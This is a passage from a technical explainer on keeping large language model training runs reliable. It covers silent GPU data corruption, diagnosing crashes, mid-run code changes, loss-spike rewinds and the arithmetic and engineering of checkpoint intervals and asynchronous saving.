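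The size of the error depends on which bit is wrong. Training programs often store numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight exponent bits. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that flipping exponent bit j, counted from 0 to 7, multiplies the number by 2^(2^j) if the bit was 0 and divides it by the same factor if the bit was 1. Flipping the lowest exponent bit therefore doubles or halves a gradient, which may go unnoticed, but flipping the highest turns a gradient of 0.001 into about 3 × 10^35.

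Real faults vary just as widely. One defective GPU at ByteDance sometimes returned nearly zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity for a matrix product that should have been −8.58 × 10^20. Another produced errors smaller than a thousandth.

A large jump in the loss, the measure of prediction error, does not necessarily mean lasting harm. Xia and colleagues injected faults into two models with about 130 million parameters. Faults in most parts of the forward pass caused large jumps that later steps gradually corrected. Faults in the queries and keys, the values that determine how much attention each token pays to the others, barely changed the loss at first but left the largest deviation at the end. Because the researchers corrupted a very large number of values, 100,000 in each affected step, the experiment shows which computations are sensitive but not how much damage a typical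 faulty GPU does. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) reports a similar range of effects in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, from harmless noise to brief spikes, NaNs and lasting changes in the parameters.

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) used real faults, comparing healthy machines with ones that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service because of silent corruption. According to the summary in *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the results show that parameters can drift badly while the loss looks normal.

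*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published measurement of silent corruption in production. Over 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance, their detector found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, or one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. Only three caused a visible failure such as a NaN loss. At this rate, a run the size of Llama 3 405B would have about 11 incidents, and the engineers would notice perhaps two. Zheng and colleagues report that Meta attributed roughly 1.4% of the failures in that run, or about six, to silent corruption. With numbers this small, the difference may not mean much.

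For its first Gemini models, Google estimated that silent corruption would affect training every one to two weeks. During the later run described in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the system repeated about 0.25% of the training steps because of suspected corruption, and 6% of those repeats confirmed a hardware fault, or about one in every 6,700 training steps. The other 94% did not, so even a system designed to look for corruption has trouble recognizing it.

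Testing the hardware before a run catches only some defects. Zheng and colleagues examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters and found that standard synthetic tests missed more than 60% of such GPUs. Some gave wrong results only for certain operations or ranges of input values. Their temperatures, clock speeds and memory-error counts looked the same as those of healthy GPUs. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in testing before deployment, while 40% appeared after about a year of use. A GPU can therefore work correctly at the start of a three-month run and be defective by the end.

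### One symptom, several causes

Even with a clear error message, engineers may not be able to tell whether the hardware or the program is at fault. Wan and colleagues traced the causes of three symptoms over one month in jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs. "Infrastructure" here means the hardware and the software that the training program runs on, and "user code" means the engineers' own program and settings.

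| Symptom | Infrastructure | User code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal memory access | 21 | 41 | 62 |
| Hang | 21 | 5 | 26 |
| NaN value | 3 | 1 | 4 |

An illegal memory access, in which a program tries to use an address it has no right to use, can result from a broken memory chip or from a GPU routine that mishandles texts of different lengths. Code caused two-thirds of these errors and faulty machines caused the rest. If an engineer wrongly blames the code, the run goes back to the same bad machine, and if they wrongly blame the machine, the program crashes again on its replacement. The cause of a hang is easier to guess because four-fifths of hangs came from the infrastructure, but a badly configured checkpoint conversion can cause one just as a fault in the network's management software can.

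An illegal memory access produces an error message, so by ByteDance's definition it should be an explicit failure. But the message identifies only the bad access, not its cause, so explicit and implicit failures are less distinct than the three classes imply.

Silent corruption can make this worse by crashing a program at a line that contains no mistake. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. The program counts the tokens going to each expert and separately records which token goes where. Zheng and colleagues describe a case in which a GPU corrupted this data, so the counts no longer matched the assignments. The program then stopped with a message about mismatched array sizes, which looked exactly like a coding error. In such cases, engineers often spend days or weeks looking for a bug and consider the hardware only after ruling out everything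 else.

A software bug can also look like a hardware fault. One alarm from the detector that Lei and colleagues built was caused by a bug that made the training software write data outside its allotted memory.

### Why a rerun may not settle the question

The owner of a small job can easily investigate a crash by running the same program on other machines. If it crashes again in the same place, the program is probably at fault.

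A run that fills the cluster has no second set of machines. If one of 1,200 machines is faulty and ten spares are available, replacing ten at random has less than a 1% chance of removing the faulty one. Borrowing a second cluster of the same size would be extremely expensive and would block everyone else's work.

Engineers can instead repeat the training on fewer GPUs, but this changes the computation. The software may divide the model differently and use different GPU routines, which changes the order of the additions. Because computers round after each addition, the order affects the result. Zheng and colleagues found that the loss differed more between training on 64 and 128 healthy GPUs than between training on 64 healthy GPUs and 64 that included a faulty one.

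Rerunning on the same machines is not conclusive either, because the fault may not recur. ByteDance's engineers once started ten runs from the same checkpoint on a cluster with a defective GPU. The loss spiked in the first two runs, and the next two showed nothing unusual. Four of the remaining six spiked, at different steps from before. Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times with identical settings on a GPU known to be faulty, and only one run went wrong. They also restarted a GPU that had failed a memory test. It then passed every test but failed again a month later.

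Finding a corrupting GPU can therefore take hours or days. One search at ByteDance took more than eight hours of stress tests. If a 9,600-GPU run had to wait for the result, eight hours of waiting would waste 76,800 GPU-hours. At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues traced the 37 numerical faults to seven servers, in investigations that each lasted from several hours to several days. In one case, the only sign was a sudden jump in 32 neighboring parameters out of 2 trillion.

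Rarer faults are even harder to find. Zheng and colleagues estimate that if a GPU visibly disturbs the loss in only one step out of 10,000, finding it through repeated replays would take nearly three times as much computing as the entire training run.

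## Why does the code change during a run, and what does that do to reliability?

If the training program never changed, engineers could largely rule it out when a run that had worked for weeks suddenly crashed. In a months-long run, they change it often. ByteDance's 1,000-GPU job, which started 28 times in ten days, had a new launch every eight or nine hours on average. Wan and colleagues don't separate the launches that followed a failure from those that followed a change. At the failure rates of the large runs compared earlier, a job of this size would have two to five unplanned interruptions in ten days, so most of the launches were probably deliberate. (At the much higher rate on Meta's older research clusters, failures alone could explain all 28.)

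### Planned changes

Engineers plan some changes before the run begins. Wan and colleagues describe five stages of a typical pretraining run, although laboratories order them differently.

| Stage | Data | Parallel layout and code |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | Text only | Few replicas; frequent small code changes while engineers check that new methods work |
| General | A broad text corpus | Full scale; repeated tuning for speed and memory use |
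| Enhancement | More science, code and mathematics, or images alongside text | Extra model parts and optimizations for the new kinds of data |
| Long context | Longer texts, for example up from 8,000 tokens to 256,000 | More machines and new ways of dividing the work |
| Annealing (optional) | Selected specialist or synthetic data | Mainly changes to the data |

The long-context stage changes the layout most. Longer texts take up more memory for intermediate results, while the memory for the parameters stays the same. They also leave fewer texts to divide among the GPUs. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, the largest of which has 375 billion parameters and trained on about 33.6 million tokens per step. A step of that size holds 4,096 texts of 8,192 tokens, but only 64 of 524,288. At the longest setting, the engineers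 used context parallelism, which splits each text across several groups of GPUs, in this case four, that exchange data to compute attention.

Code like this first runs at full scale when the stage begins. At ByteDance, the first deployment of a long-context feature caused several code failures late in the two 9,600-GPU runs. Training of the largest K2-Horizon model restarted 18 times in the 47,500 steps before the longest texts and 12 times in the 9,500 steps on them, so restarts per step more than tripled. Steps on very long texts probably take longer, which gives the hardware more time to fail, so the new layout may not be the cause.

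Changing the training data also affects how engineers monitor the run. Nearly halfway through pretraining, after 210,000 steps, the K2-Horizon team switched to a mix with more web text. They kept the model's parameters but discarded the optimizer's running averages, then raised the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, back to its peak over 1,000 steps. The average loss was 0.88 just before the switch and 1.10 just after. These values are not comparable because the texts differ, but the run's automatic monitor compares the loss with fixed limits, one of which is 0.97. Engineers have to reset such limits whenever the normal range of the loss shifts.

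*InfiX-V1* (2026) goes further and changes the model's size during pretraining. Its engineers started with a small mixture-of-experts model and enlarged it in four steps to 209 billion parameters by copying the busiest experts and stacking more layers. In their smaller experiments, adding layers partway through reached the same loss with about 20% less compute than training at full depth from the start. Such a run needs more than one configuration, because the number of experts and the number of GPUs sharing them change between stages.

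### Tuning at full scale

Engineers also change the code to make it faster. Wan and colleagues report that layouts and optimizations chosen in small tests often perform poorly at large scale, so ByteDance's engineers measure the running job and improve it as they go. They merge GPU routines, overlap communication with computation, change the parallel layout and install new versions of the underlying software.

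These changes raised MFU to 1.25 times its initial value in ByteDance's dense run and 1.58 times in its mixture-of-experts run, which by the end needed only 63% as much time for the same work. The engineers stopped that run 31 times in a month to change code or data. Even at ten minutes per stop, they would have lost about five hours, or 0.7% of the month.

The average speedup over the whole run was less than 1.58 times because MFU rose gradually. If it had risen at a steady rate, the average speed would have been about 1.29 times the initial speed. ByteDance also started with a version of the code that Wan and colleagues call naive, so better preparation might have achieved some of the speedup before launch.

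Tuning for 9,600 GPUs before the launch would have meant occupying 9,600 GPUs without training anything, which would have used 230,400 GPU-hours a day. During the run, even the slowest version of the program did useful training while the engineers worked on the next one.

### Responses to loss spikes

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the prediction error. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on a 300-billion-parameter model, distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which last longer and can lower benchmark scores to nearly random levels. It attributes spikes to particular combinations of data and optimizer state. When the training software detects a spike, it skips that update and mixes the affected texts into later batches.

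Another response is to rewind, which means resuming training from an earlier checkpoint. Many reports call this a rollback, but unlike a code rollback, it can leave the program unchanged. In the earlier *K2-V2* (2025) run, engineers let training continue through a narrow spike but rewound after a cluster of wide ones. Most of that run's spikes came in the first 40% of training. In the largest K2-Horizon model, spikes continued much later, perhaps because the learning rate stayed at its peak instead of declining.

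The K2-Horizon team's usual remedy was to resume from the latest checkpoint, at most 250 steps back. While pretraining the largest model, the team went further back 40 times, once by 4,217 steps, and 35 of those rewinds followed a spike. The latest checkpoint may not be good enough, as one episode shows. Around step 199,555, the loss rose to about 18, roughly twenty times its usual level, and the team resumed training from step 199,500. Six new attempts reached step 199,538, and five of them spiked within a few steps of it. Training got past this point only after the team rewound to step 196,000.

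The trouble recurred later, near step 200,520, where the run resumed from the same checkpoint more than forty times before a rewind to step 200,000 got it through. The team deliberately left the monitor without a limit on such repeats, so that a checkpoint that keeps failing draws an engineer's attention. Automatic requeueing of an ordinary batch job has the same weakness, since it assumes that the last saved file is a sound place to start.

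*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that simple rewinds restored training for a while but did not prevent further spikes. DeepSeek's engineers then programmed the run to respond to a spike with a short rewind and a temporary switch to a different method of routing tokens to experts. They also limited the size of certain values inside the model. A cluster's recovery software could not have made these changes to the training method on its own.

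### The public records of Marin 32B and SmolLM3

Marin, an open project that publishes its training runs as they happen, kept a detailed record of training its 32-billion-parameter model on TPUs, Google's AI chips. The team began its public report on the run's spikes on June 25, 2025.

| Step | Change | Reason or result |
|---|---|---|
| 18,500 | Three groups of TPUs instead of four; batch cut from 8,192 texts to 7,680 | Spare capacity was running out, and the batch had to be divisible by three |
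| 21,010 | Move to older TPUs; batch back to 8,192 | The newer chips were no longer reliably available |
| About 56,400 | Lower cap on the size of gradients, from 1.0 to 0.2 | Spikes continued |
| About 72,200 | Cap on unusually large parameter updates | Spikes continued, though perhaps less severely |
| 80,000 | Rebuilt optimizer state, then a different optimizer | Brief improvement, then a relapse |
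| 80,000, again | QK-Norm added to the model | Spikes disappeared |
| 160,000 | Final stage, trained twice | The first attempt had faulty data and poor shuffling |

Even the move to older chips required engineers to adjust the code that saves memory by recomputing intermediate results, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025).

QK-Norm rescales the queries and keys in attention to keep them from growing too large. The team kept the parameters from step 80,000 and added QK-Norm to the model. The loss rose at first but recovered within about 10 billion tokens, or roughly 300 steps. Marin had already trained an 8-billion-parameter model without QK-Norm and had no such trouble, and a trial run at 70 billion parameters had also been stable. Stability at a smaller and a larger size therefore did not guarantee stability in between. The team notes that Meta seems to have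 trained much larger Llama 3 models without QK-Norm, so different settings might also have worked.

The mistake in the final stage took more compute to correct. A cached dataset contained questions from a mathematics test used to evaluate the model, and the shuffling method let similar texts bunch together. Marin discarded that attempt and repeated all 32,000 steps with cleaner data and a new shuffling method. The repeated stage used 1.07 trillion tokens, about a sixth of the finished model's total.

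The second record, Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), describes the training of a smaller model, SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters and trained on 384 GPUs for nearly a month. Within hours of the first launch, training speed fell sharply. The 24-terabyte dataset had overfilled a shared storage system, so the system moved parts of the dataset to slower storage during training. The engineers copied the data to each machine's own drives, but the speed kept dropping.

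They then reproduced the drops on any single machine they chose, which ruled out a hardware fault. The cause was the data loader, the part of the program that feeds text to the model, which built an index that grew with the number of planned training steps. The drops were small with 32,000 planned steps but severe with the 3.2 million of the real run. A replacement loader fixed the speed but made the loss noisier, because it read long documents in order and a single poor document could fill a batch. The team reshuffled the data and launched again.

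After about 1 trillion tokens, the new 3-billion-parameter model scored worse on benchmarks than the company's older 1.7-billion-parameter model had at the same point, although its loss curve looked fine. The engineers traced the problem to tensor parallelism, which the older model had not used. Every GPU in a tensor-parallel group had started from the same random seed, so the parts of the model they held began with correlated values. The team fixed the bug and started over, losing work equal to 9% of the 11-trillion-token run. Its earlier tests of the new model had also used tensor parallelism, but their results had looked reasonable.

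### Stops, new bugs and doubt

Planned stops take little time away from training, but new bugs take more. In ByteDance's dense run, engineers made 20 deliberate updates to code or data and resolved 12 incidents by rolling back code. In the mixture-of-experts run, they made 31 updates and resolved 14 incidents with rollbacks. Across both runs, that is about one rollback for every two updates, although a single update may contain several changes, and some rollbacks may have removed code that was not at fault.

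Engineers can also switch off a safeguard by accident. Marin's engineers did this with their cap on large updates for several thousand steps after about step 74,000, and they think it may have contributed to the severe instability that followed.

Updates also make later failures harder to diagnose. Suppose one update in ten contains a bug that crashes the program within an hour. On a single eight-GPU machine with a mean time to failure of 47.7 days, the chance of an unrelated failure in that hour is less than 0.1%, so a crash almost certainly comes from the update. At Llama 3's failure rate, the chance is 28%. Out of 100 updates, about 10 would crash the run because of their own bugs, and about 25 of the other 90 would be followed by an unrelated failure within the hour. Engineers who blamed the new code every time would be wrong more often than right.

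The one-in-ten figure is an assumption, and error messages often help identify the cause of a failure. Still, engineers have a reason to apply updates on the same machines, since replacing machines at the same time would add another possible cause.

To check an update, ByteDance's engineers sometimes rewind several steps and train through them again. A computer that performs the same arithmetic in the same order gets the same result down to the last bit. If an update is only supposed to make training faster, the repeated steps should therefore produce exactly the same losses as before. Even a difference in the last digit, too small to see on a loss curve, means the new code calculates something differently. If a step takes 20 seconds, repeating ten of them takes a little over three minutes.

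Repeating a few steps after a code change and comparing the losses exactly has limits. A new parallel layout can change the rounding, so the losses can differ even when the code is correct. Exact comparison is also no use for changes meant to alter the loss, such as new data or a new learning rate. And a few repeated steps would not reveal a bug that appears only with an unusually long text or after a million steps.

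Changes can also shift a measurement without changing the model's behavior. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a run that moved to another cluster partway through, after which a measure of how unevenly tokens were spread among the experts fell noticeably. The training software calculated the measure from a running estimate instead of a true total, and this gave lower values after the move even though the routing had not improved. Without that explanation, engineers could easily have spent time investigating a change in the model that had not happened.

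### Should the code be frozen?

Better tests would have prevented some of this trouble, which is an argument for testing the program thoroughly and then leaving it alone. Hugging Face's rule is never to change anything without first testing that the change helps. After the third launch, SmolLM3 trained fairly uneventfully, with planned data changes and occasional restarts after machines failed. Four of the six K2-Horizon models were also stable, with at most 1.2 rewinds per 100,000 steps.

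But tests at one model size only weakly predict what will happen at another. K2-Horizon's 7-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter models trained on the same texts in the same order, with settings scaled by the same rules. The smaller model needed 43 rewinds and the larger one 13. The 375-billion-parameter model had 13.8 rewinds per 100,000 steps in its first phase, more than ten times the rate of the stable models. Some bugs, like the SmolLM3 index bug, also depend on the length of the run, so a short test can't expose them at any model size.

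A team can still freeze parts of the program. Once a stage is stable, there is little reason to change the training method until the next stage, and engineers can write and test the code for later stages in advance. There is more reason to make speed improvements during a run, because ByteDance's gains were large and exact comparison can catch many mistakes in such changes. A complete freeze would give up those gains and prevent the team from responding to a problem like Marin's at step 80,000.

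Some very large runs appear to have gone smoothly. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports only one loss spike in the whole run and attributes this stability to close monitoring and the countermeasures based on it. DeepSeek reported no irrecoverable loss spikes and no rollbacks during the entire training of DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model.

DeepSeek's statement rules out any loss spike that ruined the run, and any return to an earlier checkpoint to escape one. The run could still have had spikes that passed on their own, planned changes to data or settings, and updates that made the code faster. The statement probably doesn't rule out ordinary restarts after hardware failures either. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.8 million GPU-hours, which would mean between 20 and 60 interruptions at the rates of the large runs compared earlier. After each one, the run would normally resume from its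 latest checkpoint, which K2-Horizon, for example, counts as a restart and not a rollback.

DeepSeek still had trouble training its next large model, despite its experience with V3. *DeepSeek-V4* reports "notable instability challenges", and the company's engineers had to find new remedies.

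## How often should a run save its state, and how can it do so without slowing down?

With each failure, a synchronous run loses the time it takes to restart and the work done since the last checkpoint. Saving more often leaves less work to repeat, but each save can also delay training, whether or not anything fails.

A checkpoint of a large model can take up several terabytes. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TierCheck*, count 14 bytes per parameter: 2 for the parameter and 12 for the optimizer's more precise copy of it and two running averages. Gradients don't need to be saved, because every step computes new ones. For a model with 405 billion parameters, this comes to 5.7 terabytes. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 501-billion-parameter model, pretrained on 6,144 GPUs, with checkpoints of 7.7 terabytes, or about 15 bytes per parameter. A checkpoint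 also has to include the position in the data, the learning-rate schedule and the state of the random-number generator so that the run can continue exactly where it stopped.

### The best interval between saves

If each save pauses training for a time w, and the run trains for a time Δt between saves, saving increases the training time by a fraction w/Δt. For example, saving for five minutes after every 50 minutes of training adds 10%.

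A failure can come at any moment between two saves, so on average it destroys half an interval of work, Δt/2. If the mean time to failure is M, this loss amounts to Δt/(2M) of the run's time. The combined cost is

C = w/Δt + Δt/(2M)

The first term shrinks as the interval gets longer, and the second grows. The sum is smallest where its slope is zero:

−w/Δt² + 1/(2M) = 0, which gives Δt = √(2wM)

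At this interval the run spends as much time saving as repeating lost work. Restart time doesn't appear in the result, because a restart takes the same time however often the run saves.

Young published the formula in 1974 for long computing jobs in general, in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*. Daly refined it at Los Alamos National Laboratory for scientific computations, in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (2006). The result is now known as the Young–Daly interval. In its simplest form, Daly's refinement subtracts the save time, giving √(2wM) − w.

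Kokolis and colleagues combine all three costs in a formula for the effective training time ratio. For a long, high-priority run that spends almost no time in the queue, it simplifies to

ETTR ≈ [1 − N × r × (u + Δt/2)] / [1 + w/Δt]

where u is the time a restart takes, and N and r are again the number of nodes and the failure rate of one node, so that N × r equals 1/M. As before, Δt is the training time between saves and w the time each save holds up training.

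The numerator is the time left after subtracting a restart and half an interval of lost work for each failure. Dividing by the denominator removes the time spent saving.

Kokolis and colleagues put the failure rate of their clusters at about 5 per 1,000 node-days. At that rate, a run on 2,048 nodes (16,384 GPUs) would have 10.24 failures a day, or one every 140.6 minutes. If a save takes five minutes, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 5 × 140.6) = 37.5 minutes. With a five-minute restart, the ETTR is [1 − (5 + 18.75)/140.6] / (1 + 5/37.5) = 0.831/1.133 = 73.3%. The table compares this with a single node and with a much faster save.

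| Run | Mean time to failure | Time per save | Best interval | ETTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GPUs | 200 days | 5 minutes | 28.3 hours | 99.4% |
| 16,384 GPUs | 2.3 hours | 5 minutes | 37.5 minutes | 73.3% |
| 16,384 GPUs | 2.3 hours | 6 seconds | 5.3 minutes | 92.8% |

The owner of the single node can save about once a day and lose little time. A run on 16,384 GPUs that also takes five minutes per save loses more than a quarter of its time. Cutting the save to six seconds recovers 19.5 percentage points, equivalent to about 3,200 extra GPUs. Kokolis and colleagues similarly find that a 12,000-GPU job on their less reliable cluster would need either saves of around ten seconds or less than a sixth of the current failure rate to reach an ETTR of 90%.

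Faster saving can't eliminate all the lost time, because restarts account for half of it in the last row of the table. Even if saves took no time and the run made one at every step, the ETTR would be only about 96.4%. Faster loading wouldn't shorten restarts much, at least in one that Reflection AI timed during reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. Loading the checkpoint took 11.8% of the time between the failure and the first completed step.

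### How much the formula can be trusted

Engineers seldom know the mean time to failure precisely, and on Meta's research clusters the failure rate varied sevenfold within a year. This uncertainty has a limited effect because the best interval is proportional to the square root of the mean time to failure, and the time lost changes slowly near that interval. Doubling or halving the interval given by the formula increases the total time lost to saving and repeated work by only 25%. In the 16,384-GPU example with five-minute saves, a run that saved once an hour would have an ETTR of 69% instead of 73%. Daly's correction would shorten the interval from 37.5 to 32.5 minutes and change the ETTR by less than half a percentage point.

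The assumption that a failure destroys half an interval's work can matter more. Kokolis and colleagues point out that if the file system tends to fail during saves, the loss approaches a whole interval's work. Such failures are plausible because a run's saves put a heavy load on storage all at once.

The ETTR formula works only when the restart time plus half an interval is much shorter than the mean time to failure. Kokolis and colleagues found that it matched simulations to within about 5%, even for jobs on 8,000 GPUs. In the 16,384-GPU example with slow saves, that sum is 24 minutes, compared with a mean of 141 minutes between failures. A fuller calculation that also allows for failures during saves and restarts still gives 73%.

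At 100,000 GPUs the approximation breaks down. With a failure every 18 minutes and ten-minute restarts, and leaving out saves and repeated work, the formula gives the same 44% as the simple subtraction earlier. This charges every failure for a full restart. But when failures are this frequent, some of them interrupt a restart that is already under way and waste only part of it. If failures arrive at random, the share of time left for training is

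exp(−u/M) = exp(−10/18) = 57%

If a restart took 18 minutes, the formula would give zero, although the run would still spend 37% of its time training. The formula therefore underestimates this share at this scale, but even 57% would be a very poor result for 100,000 GPUs.

### Copying to memory while training continues

In the simplest kind of save, every GPU stops while the program writes the whole checkpoint to a remote file system. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024), a paper on ByteDance's checkpointing software, reports that saving a 175-billion-parameter model from 4,096 GPUs took 200 seconds on average. To limit these stalls, runs that rely on remote storage tend to save rarely. The paper gives 30 minutes or 100 training steps as typical intervals.

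In the Young–Daly formula, w is the time training waits for a save, which *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) calls the exposed save time. On large systems, a save can run in the background for several minutes while training waits only seconds. Engineers can therefore copy the state somewhere close first and write it to storage later, which makes w much smaller without requiring faster storage.

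The closest place to save a checkpoint is host memory, the ordinary memory attached to a machine's CPUs. Copying there is quick because the GPUs share the work. If 16,384 GPUs each save a different part of a 5.7-terabyte checkpoint, each copies only about 350 megabytes. ByteDance tested its method on machines whose GPUs have 30-gigabyte-per-second connections, which could carry that much in about a hundredth of a second. Sending the same checkpoint to remote storage at every 20-second step would mean writing about 280 gigabytes per second, or 24 petabytes a day.

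The copy has to capture the state at a single moment. The parameters and the optimizer's averages change only during the optimizer update at the end of a step, so the software can copy them during the forward and backward passes. If the copy isn't finished when the update is due, the update waits. Reflection AI calls this wait a "mutation fence". *DataStates-LLM* (2026) also lets the next step begin before host memory holds a full copy, whereas conventional asynchronous methods make that step wait.

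ByteDance's software sets aside two buffers in host memory and alternates between them. While the machine copies the current state into one buffer, it converts the previous copy in the other into a file format or sends it to another machine. After a failure, the run resumes from the latest complete copy. With only one buffer, each new copy would overwrite the old one, and a failure halfway through could leave no complete copy.

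A copy in a machine's own memory is no use if that machine breaks, so each machine also sends its copy to a peer. These backups share the network with the run's gradients and intermediate results, but the connections are partly idle while the GPUs compute. ByteDance's software splits each backup into small chunks and sends them between the training messages, so that no large transfer blocks the gradients.

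Gemini, a checkpointing system unrelated to Google's model of the same name, lets a run save its state to the memory of its own machines at every step. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2023) reported that it did not slow training for large models. Later systems mostly keep this design and try to remove the delays that appear on more GPUs.

### Slower storage behind the memory

Host memory can hold only a few recent copies, so runs also need slower storage. Evaluation jobs, for example, run on other machines and need checkpoints they can download. A run may also have to go back thousands of steps, as K2-Horizon once did, and silent corruption can go unnoticed for just as long. Frequent saving limits the damage only if engineers notice the failure quickly. ByteDance therefore keeps all its checkpoints, moving older ones from fast solid-state drives to hard disks.

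The formula also leaves out the time a background save takes to finish. Until the save is complete, a failure sends the run back to the previous checkpoint, so each failure loses on average half an interval of work plus the duration of the save. A run that relied on remote storage, saved every ten minutes and took 200 seconds to finish each save would lose about 8.3 minutes of work per failure instead of five. Wan, Han and colleagues give this as a reason to speed up the whole save even when training no longer waits for it.

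They also found several delays that were minor in small tests and serious on thousands of GPUs:

- Every replica holds the same parameters, and existing software had the first replica save them all. Those GPUs became stragglers. ByteCheckpoint spreads the work across all the replicas.
- For a 405-billion-parameter model on 8,960 GPUs, deciding which GPU should save what took 62 seconds. The plan stays the same until the program restarts, so the software now computes it once and reuses it.
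- Collecting the state of the data loader could pause training for about eight seconds. The loader's processes now prepare it one step in advance.

After these changes, a save of the 405-billion-parameter model held up training for 0.59 seconds and finished in 51 seconds.

Remote storage can also cause failures. ByteDance's platform recorded 1,104 errors from its remote file system in three months, and Reflection AI's network storage slowed down or became unreachable several times during the company's runs. Reflection AI moved checkpoint writing into a separate process on each machine, so that a hung file system blocks that process instead of the training program. If the training program crashes, the separate process can still finish writing a checkpoint that has already reached host memory.

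Reflection AI saved a checkpoint every 250 steps during pretraining, although it describes the slowdown from saving as negligible. The run recovered from 103 interruptions in 20.2 days of use, or one every 4.7 hours. At that rate, if each save delayed training by one second, the Young–Daly interval would be about three minutes. Reflection AI says its software can save as often as storage and network bandwidth allow, so with asynchronous saving, those limits may determine the interval rather than the delay to training. The company later adjusted the interval during the run and made several other changes to reduce lost time.

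### The cost of saving at every step

Wan and colleagues compared three ways of saving at every step. Their largest test used a 256-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 16,384 GPUs. They chose Megatron, a widely used training framework from Nvidia, as the example of a system that pauses training while it saves.

| Method | Training blocked per save | Training speed, compared with no saving |
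|---|---|---|
| Megatron, blocking | 12.98 s | 42.8% |
| In-memory saving, as in Gemini | 0.18 s | 96.9% |
| ByteDance's method | 0.02 s | 99.1% |

Wan and colleagues tested their own method, so the comparison may favor it. They also used L20 GPUs, which are less powerful than those in ByteDance's large pretraining runs. Nobody would use a blocking save at every step in practice, so we can learn little about real runs from the large gap between the first row and the others.

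Checkpointing can slow training by more than its blocking time. If Megatron's slowdown came entirely from the 12.98-second wait, a normal step took about 9.7 seconds. On that assumption, ByteDance's method added 0.09 seconds per step, more than four times the 0.02 seconds it blocked training, and Gemini's method added 0.31 seconds. The extra time probably comes from background copies competing with training for memory and network bandwidth.

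Saving at every step may therefore be slightly too frequent. With an added 0.09 seconds per save and a failure every 2.3 hours, the Young–Daly interval is 38 seconds, or about four steps. Saving and repeated work would then take about 0.5% of the run's time, compared with 1% when saving at every step. A team might reasonably accept this small difference to avoid choosing an interval.

The comparison in *ByteCheckpoint* is closer to normal practice. Wan, Han and colleagues saved a 70-billion-parameter model every 100 steps on 4,800 GPUs. Each save paused training for 0.36 seconds with ByteCheckpoint and 4.70 seconds with Megatron's newer distributed checkpointing, which also saves in the background. If a step takes ten seconds, even the longer pause takes up less than 0.5% of the time. Any reasonable asynchronous method is therefore good enough for a run that saves this rarely, and methods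 with shorter pauses matter because they let the run save more often.

### Where the copies have to be

A saved copy is useful only if it survives the failure the run must recover from. Han and colleagues match three storage locations to three kinds of failure. After a software crash, the machine still works, and its host memory may still hold the latest copy. If the machine itself fails, that memory is lost, but a copy in another machine's memory survives. If a whole rack loses power, the run needs a copy in remote storage.

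To save often with little overhead, the TierCheck system writes a full checkpoint only occasionally. In between, it keeps compressed records of each step's changes in local and peer memory. Recovery starts from the last full checkpoint and replays the changes. In tests, TierCheck recovered from machine failures 1.8 to 3.5 times faster than the systems it was compared with. Those tests used only 16 GPUs, though, so they don't show how it would behave on thousands.

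Data-parallel replicas all hold the same parameters, so some systems recover by copying state from a live replica instead of from a backup. But many runs divide the optimizer's state among the replicas to save GPU memory. Each part of that state then exists on only one GPU, so the run needs another copy somewhere.

Backing up a machine's state on a neighboring machine can fail at ByteDance. When engineers can't quickly tell which machine in a parallel group is faulty, the recovery system may remove the whole group. In the two 9,600-GPU runs, this kind of removal resolved 24 of 300 incidents. A pipeline group in such a run spans eight machines. If a machine and its backup are in the same pipeline group, removing that group loses both copies, and the run has to fall back on older files in slower storage.

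ByteDance therefore stores each GPU's backup outside all of that GPU's parallel groups. Wan and colleagues give an example with 16 GPUs, numbered 0 to 15, arranged in tensor groups of two, pipelines of four stages and two replicas. GPUs 8 and 9 exchange backups with GPUs 2 and 3.

Suppose the numbering runs through one replica after the other, so that GPUs 0 to 7 form the first replica and GPUs 8 to 15 the second. GPU 8 then belongs to three groups:

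- a tensor group with GPU 9;
- a pipeline group with GPUs 10, 12 and 14;
- a data-parallel group with GPU 0.

GPU 2 is in none of them. If the recovery system removes GPU 8's entire pipeline, the backup on GPU 2 survives. It also survives if the system removes the data-parallel group of GPUs 0 and 8. A backup on GPU 10, the next stage of the same pipeline, would survive the failure of GPU 8 alone but not the removal of the pipeline. (In a run that has only one kind of parallel group, ByteDance's software uses neighboring machines after all.)

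TierCheck, by Han and colleagues, instead always puts the backup on a nearby machine in the same rack, without regard to parallel groups. This keeps frequent backup traffic off the slower connections between racks, but a rack failure destroys both copies. For Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, about one hardware failure in 19 affects a whole rack, based on planning rates from Quirk and colleagues. If the run also saved to remote storage every 30 minutes, it would have to repeat about 15 minutes of work after such a failure. Averaged over all failures, that is less than a minute each, so the choice is reasonable if whole racks are the only concern. This placement suits a recovery system like ByteDance's less well, because neighboring machines often belong to the same pipeline.

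### Reloading under a different layout

The simplest way to save a model divided across GPUs is for each GPU to write its part to a file and read the same file back after a restart. This works as long as the model is still divided the same way. In a months-long run, the division often changes because the number of available machines changes or because engineers adjust it to train faster or on longer texts. A GPU may then need parts of several old files.

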